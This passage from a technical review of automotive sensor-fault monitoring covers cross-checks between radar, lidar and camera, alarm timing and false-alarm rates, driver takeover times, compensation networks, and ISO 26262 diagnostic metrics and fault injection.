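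In a separate scenario, absent from the monitor's training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and this mismatch triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s (30 km/h), the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The monitor did not control the brakes, so the experiment shows only that the car had time to stop.

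The alarm stopped as the car approached, when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera both failed to detect the deer, so their outputs both showed a clear road, every test passed and the monitor reported no fault. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view. Between the two alarms, the failure was silent even though the monitor was working, two sensors covered the deer and the radar had recently detected it. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could use earlier detections, since the deer is unlikely to have disappeared.

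### Correcting the distance instead of raising an alarm

Some systems go further and try to repair the output. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, corrected the distance to a stop sign on a small model car with a lidar and a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour. A network that forecasts time series predicts the next distance from recent ones, and a second network with only 921 adjustable values uses the forecast to suggest a repaired distance. The lidar determines how much of the repair the car applies:

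w = (|camera distance − lidar distance| − τ_low) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

final distance = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × repaired distance

The full formula also raises w to a chosen power. Suppose the two thresholds, the τ values, are 0.1 m and 0.5 m, and the camera measures 2.0 m and the lidar 1.7 m. The gap is 0.3 m, so w is 0.5. If the repaired distance is 1.6 m, the car uses 1.8 m. If the gap were below 0.1 m, the car would keep the camera's distance.

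Tsai and colleagues altered recorded distances by shifting them, lowering the camera's confidence and blanking out sections. They then measured the typical error (root mean square error) of several methods.

| Method | Typical error under strong corruption |
|---|---|
| RACF | 0.32 m |
| Conventional filter combining measurements over time | 0.45 m |
| Forecast alone | 0.50 m |
| Lidar alone | 0.60 m |

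RACF's error was about 36% lower than that of the forecast alone. The comparison with the lidar is less meaningful, because Tsai and colleagues used the camera's own uncorrupted distance as the ground truth, and their lidar scans only one flat layer with few points.

They then drove the car towards stop signs and overlaid a patch on the sign in the camera image for 0.5 to 3 seconds. This was a deliberate attack, but anything that briefly hides a sign would have a similar effect. The car stopped in time at all 30 signs without the patch, at 5 with the patch, and at 24 with both the patch and the correction. Most of the six failures came when the patch lasted the full 3 seconds, because a forecast becomes less reliable the longer it replaces measurements. These counts are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also describes ten runs with two stops each, which would total 20 stops.

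When the camera and lidar disagree, RACF treats the camera as wrong without establishing which sensor failed. If a reflection caused the lidar to report a false distance, the two distances would diverge and the car would start to replace a correct camera distance with a forecast. The harm would depend on the second network, which Tsai and colleagues trained to leave clean measurements nearly unchanged.

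### When one cause misleads every sensor

Every check that relies on disagreement between sources fails when the sources share an error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the earlier example of a pedestrian beside a glass wall, all three sensors could report the same ghost, and every comparison between them would pass.

The result can be worse if only two sensors are misled. Suppose the camera's network correctly ignores the reflection because it is inside a window frame, but the lidar and radar still detect a ghost pedestrian. A monitor that looks for the explanation with the fewest faults will then flag the camera, the only correct sensor, for missing a pedestrian.

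Networks can share an error even when their sensors do not. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that were trained on similar data and assign the same wrong label to an object. Comparing their outputs cannot reveal the error. The deer may be another example. Nothing suggests that the camera or lidar data were corrupted, and both detectors were networks whose training data may have included few deer or none.

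The usual reply is that different sensors rely on different physics, so few causes affect all of them in the same way. The deer scenario partly supports this, because the radar detected what two networks had missed. Fog also supports it, because it has little effect on radar. But glass reflects light, laser pulses and radio waves with the same geometry, so combining different sensors gives less protection against errors caused by reflections.

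Tests have barely examined causes of error that affect several sensors at once. Tsai and colleagues corrupted only the camera's measurements and left the lidar intact, which is the easiest case for a cross-check. Antonante and colleagues included fog and rain but averaged the results over all conditions. Neither group tested its sensors in front of a reflective wall.

A map could help with the glass wall. If it shows a building where the sensors report a pedestrian, software can discard the pedestrian as a reflection or as someone indoors. This check fails if the reflector is a parked lorry or anything else not on the map. It also doesn't remove the radar ghost that appears in front of the glass.

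Another vehicle could share its object list, but a flat mirror puts an object's image in the same place for every observer, so a second car facing the same glass could confirm the ghost behind it. But the position of the radar ghost in front of the glass depends on where the radar is, so two cars would report it in different places and could recognise it as false. Neither Antonante and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues compared detections with a map of buildings or with another vehicle's reports, so their results provide no evidence on how well either check works.

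## How reliable and how early must a warning be?

A warning is early enough if the vehicle can finish responding before it reaches something its sensors can no longer detect. It is reliable enough if responding to every warning, including false ones, is acceptable. These requirements conflict, because a monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act. The right balance depends on the response, which can take from milliseconds to many seconds.

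### The time each response needs

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 m every second. The table shows how far it gets during five possible responses.

| Response | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Giving corrupted data less weight | 0.034 s | 1 m |
| Washing the lens | 3 s | 83 m |
| Slowing to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² | 5.6 s | 123 m |
| Stopping at 3 m/s² | 9.3 s | 129 m |
| Handing over to a driver, who then stops at 6 m/s² | 7.6 s | 148 m |

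Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the first time in the table and reported it in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. For every frame, their network computes how much to rely on each part of its camera and lidar data. The other rows use assumed times and braking rates.

Reweighting is almost instant, but it only helps if another sensor covers the same part of the scene. Washing the lens can restore the missing data, but the spray briefly worsens the view, and washing does nothing about glare or fog.

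Slowing down shortens the distance the car needs for every later response. At 60 km/h, a three-second takeover followed by a hard stop takes 73 m, about half the distance at 100 km/h.

A stop to a minimal risk condition doesn't depend on a driver, but the vehicle has to steer for 129 m using the sensors that triggered the alarm. If it stops in its lane, the traffic behind has to avoid it.

If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond to a handover at 27.8 m/s, the car travels 83.3 m before braking begins. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes another v²/2a, which is 64.3 m at 6 m/s².

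If the driver does not respond, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, requires the system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. A car travelling at 100 km/h that waited 10 seconds for the driver and then braked at 3 m/s² would travel 406 m from the start of the takeover request.

### How long drivers take

When a self-driving car asks a person to take over, drivers in experiments take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on such cars. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually a small turn of the steering wheel or a press of the brake pedal.

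Drivers responded faster, in 1.14 seconds on average, in 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Most were probably test drivers watching for trouble, and if so, the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading or watching a film would respond.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because a minority of drivers take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, the slowest of those drivers would have travelled 714 m before taking over.

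In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers took longer in heavy traffic, averaging 3.5 seconds compared with 2.6 seconds in light traffic. A phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they get more notice. In another experiment, they took 2.1 seconds on average when the car gave them 5 seconds' notice and 2.9 seconds when it gave them 7. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver was rushed, and rushed drivers tend to overreact.

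Researchers have suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested notice exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. Adding these two averages gives 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 240 m. The alerts that NHTSA found immediately before Tesla crashes gave drivers almost none of this time.

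A warning can come too early. A driver who is asked to take over long before any problem is visible may assume the request is a false alarm and ignore it.

### After the driver's first action

The danger doesn't end when the driver first acts. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of real drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems and selected 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. They measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing.

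In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The closing conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter lasted longer than 5 seconds.

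These figures show that a warning has to leave time for braking to take effect. They aren't evidence that taking over made things worse. Time to collision falls by one second every second if neither vehicle changes speed, and Wang and Zhou chose these cases because the gap was still closing.

The braking rate of 6 m/s² in the handover calculation may also be optimistic. When the car was closing rapidly, the drivers' hardest braking in the first three seconds had a median of 3.3 m/s². Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate would take 117 m instead of 64 m, although many of these drivers only needed to match the speed of the vehicle ahead.

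Some of the recordings may include silent failures that drivers corrected. In 97 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the video shows a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show the cause. About two-thirds of the clips in the whole collection come from cars running the manufacturer's own system, and the recording equipment could not capture which vehicle that system was tracking. The error may therefore have been in that equipment's perception rather than the driving system's.

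### Seeing as far as the car needs to stop

When a monitor detects degraded data, nobody knows where the next undetected obstacle will be. The safe assumption is that it lies just beyond the network's reliable detection range. The warning therefore has to come while that range is still longer than the distance the car needs to respond and stop.

In the earlier fog example, visibility was 113 m, but a network that needed more contrast could detect a sign only within 54 m. The table shows the highest speed from which a car braking at 6 m/s² could stop within each distance.

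| Reliable detection distance | Driver responds in 3 s | Car responds in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 148 m | 100 km/h | 141 km/h |
| 113 m | 83 km/h | 122 km/h |
| 54 m | 47 km/h | 81 km/h |

If fog thickens gradually, the car can lower its speed as the detection distance shrinks, without waiting for an alarm. UN Regulation No. 157 includes this idea as a "maximum operational speed", which the system selects according to the environment and the current capability of its sensors.

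A splash of mud or a turn into low sun can cut the detection distance from one frame to the next. At 100 km/h, a car that can detect obstacles only 54 m ahead cannot stop in time for a stationary one at that distance, even if its monitor responds at once. Only a response that restores the missing information within a few frames can help in that case.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose harmful corruption is present in 1 of every 10,000 ten-second windows of driving, and a monitor flags 95% of the affected windows and 1% of the others. The table shows the expected results for a million windows, or about 2,800 hours of driving.

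| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No harmful corruption | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At 360 windows an hour, a driver would hear 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 105 for each real one. The driver would probably stop paying attention long before the first real alarm.

The monitor correctly passes 99% of good windows, but good windows are so common that the 1% it flags by mistake far outnumber the bad windows. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,500 good windows.

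The same monitor's alarms would be much more reliable where corruption is common. If harmful corruption were present in 1 of every 10 windows while a car drove through fog, 91% of the alarms would be real. This assumes that the monitor still falsely flags only 1% of good windows, but it may flag more of them in fog that the detector can handle.

Another option is to require two alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors in successive windows were independent and the corruption lasted through both, this would still catch 90% of the harmful cases and reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, and 47% of alarms would be real. But the second window takes another ten seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 m. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a wet road or a bright sky that causes one false alarm will often still be there ten seconds later.

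### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Studies of monitors often use the AUROC to measure how well alarm scores separate bad cases from good ones. If the monitor's scores for good and bad windows followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be above 99%, yet more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it measures how often a bad window scores higher than a good one, regardless of how rare bad windows are on the road.

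It also averages over every possible alarm setting, including settings that no car could use. Two monitors can have the same AUROC of 75% and be very different in practice:

- Monitor A gives half of the bad windows higher scores than any good window. It cannot tell the other half from good windows.
- Monitor B gives every bad window a higher score than three-quarters of the good windows, but the remaining quarter of the good windows score higher still.

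Monitor A can catch half of the bad windows with no false alarms. Monitor B must flag a quarter of the good windows to catch any bad ones, which would mean 90 false alarms an hour.

The AUROC does not measure warning time either. Wang and Zhou predicted whether a driver would take over in the next quarter of a second. Their measure compares how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead with how fast it would be closing with a typical human driver in control. Adding it raised the AUROC from 75.6% to 76.5%. They wanted to explain takeovers, not build an alarm, and a quarter of a second would be too little warning however high the AUROC.

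A report on a monitor is more useful if it gives:

- the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, at the alarm setting the car would use
- the share of harmful episodes caught, for each kind of corruption
- the time between the alarm and the last moment at which the response would still work, including the shortest times
- the share of alarms that would be real, with the assumed frequency of harmful corruption

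Measuring false alarms and missed cases takes a lot of driving. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/T an hour. Showing that false alarms happen less than once in 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours without one. Missed cases are harder to measure, because if 1 window in 10,000 is bad, a car has to drive for about 2,800 hours to collect 100 bad windows.

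### Matching the alarm to the response

A false alarm that starts the lens washer wastes some water, while one that stops a car on a motorway can cause a crash. Stopping the car should therefore require stronger evidence than starting the washer.

Let B be the benefit of responding when something is wrong, C the harm of responding when nothing is wrong, and p the probability that an alarm is real. Responding is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, if p is greater than C / (B + C).

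If washing a dirty lens does 1,000 times as much good as a needless wash does harm, the car should wash the lens whenever p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above about 0.1%. If a justified stop does 10 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the car should stop only if p is above about 9%. An alarm that is real 0.94% of the time therefore justifies washing the lens but not stopping.

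A vehicle can respond in stages, with a mild response at the first alarm and a stronger one if the problem continues. If the first response is to wash the lens and this restores the image, dirt was probably the cause. If it doesn't, the car has more reason to slow down. Responding in stages takes time, so it suits slow changes such as gathering fog better than a sudden loss of visibility.

### Giving damaged data less weight

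Some systems compensate for corruption continuously, without an alarm. The network by Tao and colleagues plans a path directly from camera and lidar data. Its main feature is that it can ignore the damaged part of an image and keep using the rest.

For training, software added 13 kinds of simulated fault to clean data, 8 for the camera and 5 for the lidar. It recorded the damage M to each part of the data, from 0 for intact to 1 for destroyed. The network learned to estimate an unreliability value V for each part, with this target:

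V after damage = V before damage × exp(αM)

For most of the network's outputs, α is 3, so the value V for a destroyed part should be e³ (about 20) times its clean value. The network then multiplies the features from each part by a weight of exp(−ηV), where η is a constant learned in training. With an η of 0.2, for example, a clean part with a V of 1 would have a weight of 0.82, and a destroyed part with a V of 20 would have a weight of 0.02. A second step sets how much the network relies on the camera as a whole relative to the lidar as a whole.

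Tao and colleagues tested the network in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes that averaged 1.5 km. Every frame of a run had the same kind of fault. They compared the results with those of TransFuser, an established network that also combines camera and lidar data but does not estimate how reliable each part is. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light.

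| Corrupted sensor | TransFuser | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The improvement was consistent, but each score varied by 5 to 7 points between the three runs. The test used new routes but the same 13 kinds of fault as in training. The comparison included no runs with clean sensors, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance the method recovers.

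The network copes less well when a sensor is lost completely. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates can then no longer show which parts are reliable. In their measurements, the lidar's share of trust fell by 0.47 when the lidar signal was lost, but the camera's share fell by only 0.11 when the camera signal was lost. They suggest adding a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback plan.

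When both sensors got worse together, the network gave the lidar less weight and the camera more. The two weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, even when both sensors are unreliable.

The network also responded weakly to a shift in colour, which raised V to only 1.1 times its clean value. This is partly by design, because the software rated even the strongest colour shifts as mild damage of about 11%, for which the target was 1.4 times the clean value. Tao and colleagues did not establish whether the colour shift affected the driving. Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors, however, mostly failed when images lost their colour.

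### Driving with stored images of the road

Compensation can also use information that the weather cannot corrupt. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave driving networks a memory of the road ahead, made from Google Street View images taken about every 5 m. The system looks up 20 images covering the next 100 m of the car's route. If snow covers the camera, a stop sign may still be visible in the stored images. The lookup and extra processing add 9 milliseconds per frame.

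Yeon and colleagues overlaid pictures of dirt and frost on camera images from real drives and compared a driving network with and without the memory. The score combines measures of safety, progress and comfort, and higher is better. The percentages are drops from the same network's score with a clean camera.

| Camera image | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 (−10.9%) | 45.1 (−7.2%) |
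| Handprints | 40.3 (−10.2%) | 45.4 (−6.6%) |
| Frost | 34.6 (−22.9%) | 38.1 (−21.6%) |
| Mild mud | 42.3 (−5.8%) | 47.9 (−1.4%) |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 (−53.2%) | 32.8 (−32.5%) |

The average performance drop shrank from 20.6% to 13.9%. Most of this improvement was in heavy mud. Frost lowered the network's performance by about 10 points with or without the memory.

The memory can also be wrong, for example because the images are out of date or the car has misjudged its position. Yeon and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored images with images from 500 m away. A version that relied only on the stored images lost 19.6% of its score. The full system lost 6.8%, because it can fall back on a fixed set of learned values when the stored images don't fit the situation. Its attention to this fallback rose from 29% to 97%. These results don't measure protection against a dirty camera.

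The images stored in the memory show permanent features such as signs, crossings and lane layouts, but they cannot show a pedestrian who is in the road now. The memory can still make the car more cautious where pedestrians are likely. In one left turn with a clean camera, while a crossing was still out of view, the network planned an average speed of 18.2 km/h with the memory and 24.2 km/h without it.

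### Compensation that hides a failing sensor

A system that compensates well for a fault can hide it. If the car still drives smoothly with a failing camera, neither the passengers nor the owner has a reason to get the camera repaired.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each provide harmful data 1% of the time, independently of each other. Both then do so at once 0.01% of the time. If the camera fails permanently and the lidar takes over, the car has no good data from either sensor 1% of the time. This is 100 times as often as before, but the car may drive as well as it did until the lidar's data also become harmful.

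Benchmarks can encourage a car to keep driving when it cannot see. In the simulator tests by Tao and colleagues, a car that stops for this reason loses points for failing to complete the route. With a corrupted camera, their network completed 91% of the route on average, but its infraction factor was only 0.51. Although it did better than TransFuser on both measures, a car that commits that many infractions should probably slow down or stop.

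Compensation is still worth using, since a car that ignores a smear on its lens is safer than one that is misled by it. It also allows more time to produce a more reliable warning. A monitor that has to prevent a crash has only seconds, but one that only has to send the car to a workshop can average its measurements over ten minutes, which would remove most brief false alarms.

The system therefore has to report how much it is compensating, and some of its internal values show this more clearly than others. In the network by Tao and colleagues, simulated mud on the lens reduced the camera's share of trust by only 0.02, which would be easy to miss, but raised the camera's average unreliability value to 11.8 times its clean level. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its planned path, which Tao and colleagues propose as a signal for a separate safety controller.

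PriorEye has no equivalent signal for a dirty camera. Its attention to the fallback shows only whether the stored images fit the situation. A car using PriorEye would need a separate camera monitor to trigger slowing down, because the stored images cannot show pedestrians who are currently nearby.

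## How does automotive reliability engineering handle a faulty sensor?

Automotive engineers assess how dangerous a sensor's failure would be, list the ways the sensor can break, and build in checks that detect each kind of fault before it can do harm. ISO 26262 sets out this process for a car's electrical and electronic systems. The checks test whether the electronics are working but don't assess image quality. The example below follows a front camera through the process.

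### From hazard to integrity level

Engineers start by listing hazards for the whole vehicle, such as "the car does not brake for a vehicle ahead". They pair each hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of injuries | S0: none | S3: life-threatening or fatal |
| Exposure to the situation | E0: incredibly unlikely | E4: high probability |
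| Controllability by the driver | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

If a car at motorway speed does not brake for a queue of traffic, people could die (S3), and the situation is common (E4). If a driver is supervising and most drivers could still brake in time (C2), the three ratings add up to 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. In a driverless car nobody can step in (C3), so the same hazard is ASIL D. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is also typically ASIL D, while losing the brake lights is typically ASIL B.

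Exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs, not how often the camera fault occurs. Engineers assume the failure has happened when they assign the rating, and account for its likelihood later, in the hardware metrics.

The standard's descriptions of the levels are guidance, so the ratings involve judgement and two companies can rate the same hazard differently. SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, has published separate advice to make the ratings more consistent.

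Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, for example that no camera fault may stop the car from braking for a vehicle ahead. The hazard's ASIL applies to that goal and to the parts involved, including the camera, its cable and the computer that receives the images.

### Listing what can break

Engineers next carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each component, they list the ways it can fail and find the causes and effects of each failure. They then rank the failures by risk, which combines probability with severity, and act on the worst.

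Ceccarelli and Secci built their list of camera failures this way and also reviewed the known remedies. Circuits inside the camera can find and correct dead pixels, and a heated lens reduces condensation. Software can easily detect an entirely black image but can hardly recover the original. Ceccarelli and Secci concluded that essentially every individual failure has a remedy, but that nobody had combined the remedies to protect against all the failures.

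ISO 26262 separates random hardware failures from systematic faults. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks unpredictably, and engineers can estimate how often this occurs. A systematic fault is built into the design and affects every unit in the same way. Possenti and colleagues classify a light receiver's loss of sensitivity as a random failure, and firmware crashes and errors in the image signal processor as systematic faults. The standard assigns no failure rate to systematic faults. Companies control them through reviews, tests and documentation, which become stricter as the ASIL rises.

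### The built-in checks

Engineers assign at least one check to each dangerous failure mode. The table shows five common checks and their blind spots.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test pattern | A broken converter or readout circuit | A cracked lens |
| Frame counter and time stamp | Frozen, lost or late frames | Wrong pixel values in a new frame |
| Checksum | Data altered on the cable | Data that were wrong before they reached the cable |
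| Watchdog | A processor that has hung | A processor that runs on time but calculates wrongly |
| Voltage and temperature monitors | A failing power supply, overheating | Faults that occur at normal voltage and temperature |

To produce a test pattern, the image sensor sends known electrical values through its own circuits, often in a few extra rows outside the visible picture. The receiving computer compares what arrives with the expected values, and a mismatch means something between the pixels and the computer is broken. The pattern involves no light, so it can't detect faults in the lens.

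A frame counter gives each new image a number one higher than the last. A repeated number means the picture has frozen, and a skipped number means a frame is missing. The image sensor itself has to set the number, because the software that forwards the images could put new numbers on the same old picture.

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver calculates again. The simplest kind is a sum. If four pixels have the values 20, 20, 200 and 200, the sender sends 440 along with them. If interference on the cable changed the first pixel to 84, the receiver would get 504 and reject the data. But if it also changed the last pixel to 136, the sum would still be 440 and the receiver would accept the data. Vehicle links therefore use a cyclic redundancy check, which depends on the position of each bit as well as its value. With a 32-bit check, random data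 has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of passing.

A watchdog is a timer that runs separately from the processor. The processor has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it doesn't, the watchdog restarts the processor or shuts it down. Voltage and temperature monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. They are useful because a low supply voltage can disturb the conversion of charge into numbers, and heat adds noise to the image, well before either stops the camera.

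A washed-out image of a low sun passes all five checks. The test pattern is right, the counter advances, the checksum matches, the processor resets its watchdog, and the voltage and temperature are normal.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

A vehicle must detect a fault and respond to it in less than the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could lead to if no safety mechanism acts.

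Suppose a car at 100 km/h can detect a stationary vehicle 80 m ahead and needs 64 m to stop at 6 m/s². If the camera image freezes just before such a vehicle comes into range, the car can travel another 16 m, or just under 0.6 seconds, before it has to brake. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the computer raises an alarm after three repeated frames, detection takes 0.1 seconds. That leaves nearly 0.5 seconds to switch to another sensor or start braking, which is too short for the driver to take over, since drivers need several times as long.

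The interval suits faults that begin at a definite moment. For a camera that drifts out of alignment over months, engineers would have to decide how much drift counts as a fault before they could say when the interval starts.

### Counting failures

Reliability engineers measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that its checks detect or control.

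Suppose a camera has a total failure rate of 500 FIT, all of its failures are dangerous, and its checks cover 97% of them. These numbers are invented.

| Failure | Rate | Coverage | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixel values from the image sensor | 200 FIT | 97% | 6 FIT |
| Data altered on the cable | 150 FIT | 99% | 1.5 FIT |
| Frozen or lost frames | 100 FIT | 99% | 1 FIT |
| Power supply or overheating | 50 FIT | 87% | 6.5 FIT |
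| Total | 500 FIT | 97% | 15 FIT |

If a million cars with this camera each drove for 400 hours a year, about 200 cameras would fail annually, and the checks would miss about six of those failures.

The single-point fault metric shows how well a design is protected against faults that are dangerous on their own:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (undetected dangerous rate / total rate)

For the camera this is 1 − 15/500, or 97%. The latent fault metric covers failures in the checks themselves. If the circuit that compares frame counters fails, the car drives as before, but nothing will detect the next frozen image.

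latent fault metric = 1 − (latent rate / (total rate − undetected dangerous rate))

Suppose the checking circuits themselves have a failure rate of 100 FIT, and a self-test at every start detects all but 40 FIT of these failures. The total failure rate is now 600 FIT, and the latent fault metric is 1 − 40/585, or 93%.

ISO 26262 sets targets for both metrics and for the remaining rate of dangerous failures. It recommends these targets for ASIL B, requires them for ASIL C and D, and sets none for ASIL A.

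| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric, at least | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric, at least | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Remaining dangerous failure rate, below | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

The camera's 97% just meets the requirement for ASIL C but falls short of the 99% required for ASIL D. To reach 99%, the engineers would have to cut the undetected rate to 5 FIT, which they could do by raising the coverage of the image sensor and the power supply to 99%.

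The limit in the last row of the table covers everything that serves a safety goal, so the camera, computer and brakes share the 10 FIT allowed for ASIL D. This absolute limit is needed because the percentages can make a design look safer than it is. For example, counting the checking circuits raises the camera's single-point metric from 97% to 97.5%, although the same 15 FIT of dangerous failures go undetected.

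### Environmental tests and the source of the rates

Before production, manufacturers put sample sensors through environmental qualification. They heat, cool, shake and soak the samples, spray them with salt water and blow dust at them, then check that they still work. These tests address several of the failures that Ceccarelli and Secci list, such as corrosion in sea air and water inside the housing.

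Such tests also help to estimate failure rates. Waiting for a part to fail at 500 FIT would take two million hours on average, so engineers speed up ageing with heat. A standard formula gives the acceleration:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures T are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on how the part fails. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common value, an hour at 125 °C ages a chip about as much as 78 hours at 55 °C.

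Suppose 231 chips all survive 1,000 hours at 125 °C. That equals about 18 million hours of normal use without a failure, so engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 per 18 million hours, or about 170 FIT. This is a loose limit for a single chip, and it covers only failures that heat accelerates. A FIT value in a safety analysis is therefore an estimate, often based on reliability handbooks and past returns as well as tests.

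Qualification tests show that a sensor can survive its operating environment, but not that its data will remain useful there. For example, a camera can come through a water-jet test undamaged with its lens still covered in drops.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

If the camera in the example is fail-silent, the failures that would have produced wrong images, at a rate of 485 FIT, produce missing images instead. But the car also loses the camera whenever a check raises a false alarm.

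Fail-silent parts suit functions that a car can do without for a while, such as cruise control with an attentive driver. A driverless car can't stop perceiving the road at 100 km/h, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps the car driving after a fault, perhaps at reduced speed, until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

A car needs redundant sensors to keep driving after one fails. If its cameras can't detect their own faults, it needs three, because comparing two doesn't show which one is wrong. If each camera reliably stops sending images when it fails, two are enough, because the car can use the other one. The two cameras also need separate power supplies and cables, or one blown fuse would disable both.

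Redundancy can also reduce the engineering work each part requires. Under a rule called ASIL decomposition, engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent parts that each meet ASIL B. They label each part B(D), meaning it is built to level B in a level D design. Headlights are a simple example at a lower level. A car has at least two, so each can meet ASIL A in a design that meets ASIL B.

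Decomposition relaxes the rules for developing each part, but the hardware metrics for the safety goal stay at their original level. Decomposition also depends on the two parts failing independently. A camera and a lidar might be electrically independent and still report the same nonexistent object in front of a glass wall.

### Testing by breaking things on purpose

Fault injection can mean subjecting hardware to different temperatures or voltages, or feeding software strange inputs, according to the survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020).

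In a safety analysis, engineers usually inject faults to support a claim of diagnostic coverage. If they inject 1,000 faults into the camera and its checks catch 970, the measured coverage is 97%. With that many trials, the true coverage could be from about 96% to 98%, so the rate of undetected faults could be from 10 to 20 FIT. The result also assumes that the injected faults resemble those that occur in use. Possenti and colleagues therefore advise against using their own simulated sensor faults for such figures.

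Researchers have also applied fault injection to complete driving systems. AVFI, a tool from 2018, injects faults into the sensor data, neural networks, or other hardware and software of a car in the CARLA simulator. Its successor, DriveFI, searches for the moments when a fault would do the most harm.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested DriveFI on two driving systems, one from NVIDIA and Baidu's Apollo. They defined a safety margin:

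δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if it reduces δ from a positive value to zero or below. In one simulated scene, another vehicle cut in on a motorway and reduced the margin from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment DriveFI changed the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With the original 20 m margin, the same fault might have done no harm.

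Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 possible faults in which a software module's output jumps to its minimum or maximum. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so they instead built a statistical model of how errors spread through the driving system and used it to predict δ after each fault. The model identified 561 critical faults in under four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous when injected. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

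By contrast, 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no hazards. About 2% of the single-bit errors altered the steering, throttle or brake commands without any error message, and the car recovered every time. One reason is that the driving systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error rarely lasts long enough to matter. Their software also smooths measurements and commands over time. Another 7% of injections crashed or froze the computer, which a backup system could detect.

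The contrast probably overstates the advantage of the search. If the 5,000 injections had been a random sample of the 98,400 listed faults, about 23 should have been among the 460 hazardous ones. Many of the injected faults must have been milder, such as single-bit errors in the processor. The results also concern computing errors that usually last only an instant, whereas a cracked lens corrupts every frame.

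### Broken sensors in a car that combines camera and lidar

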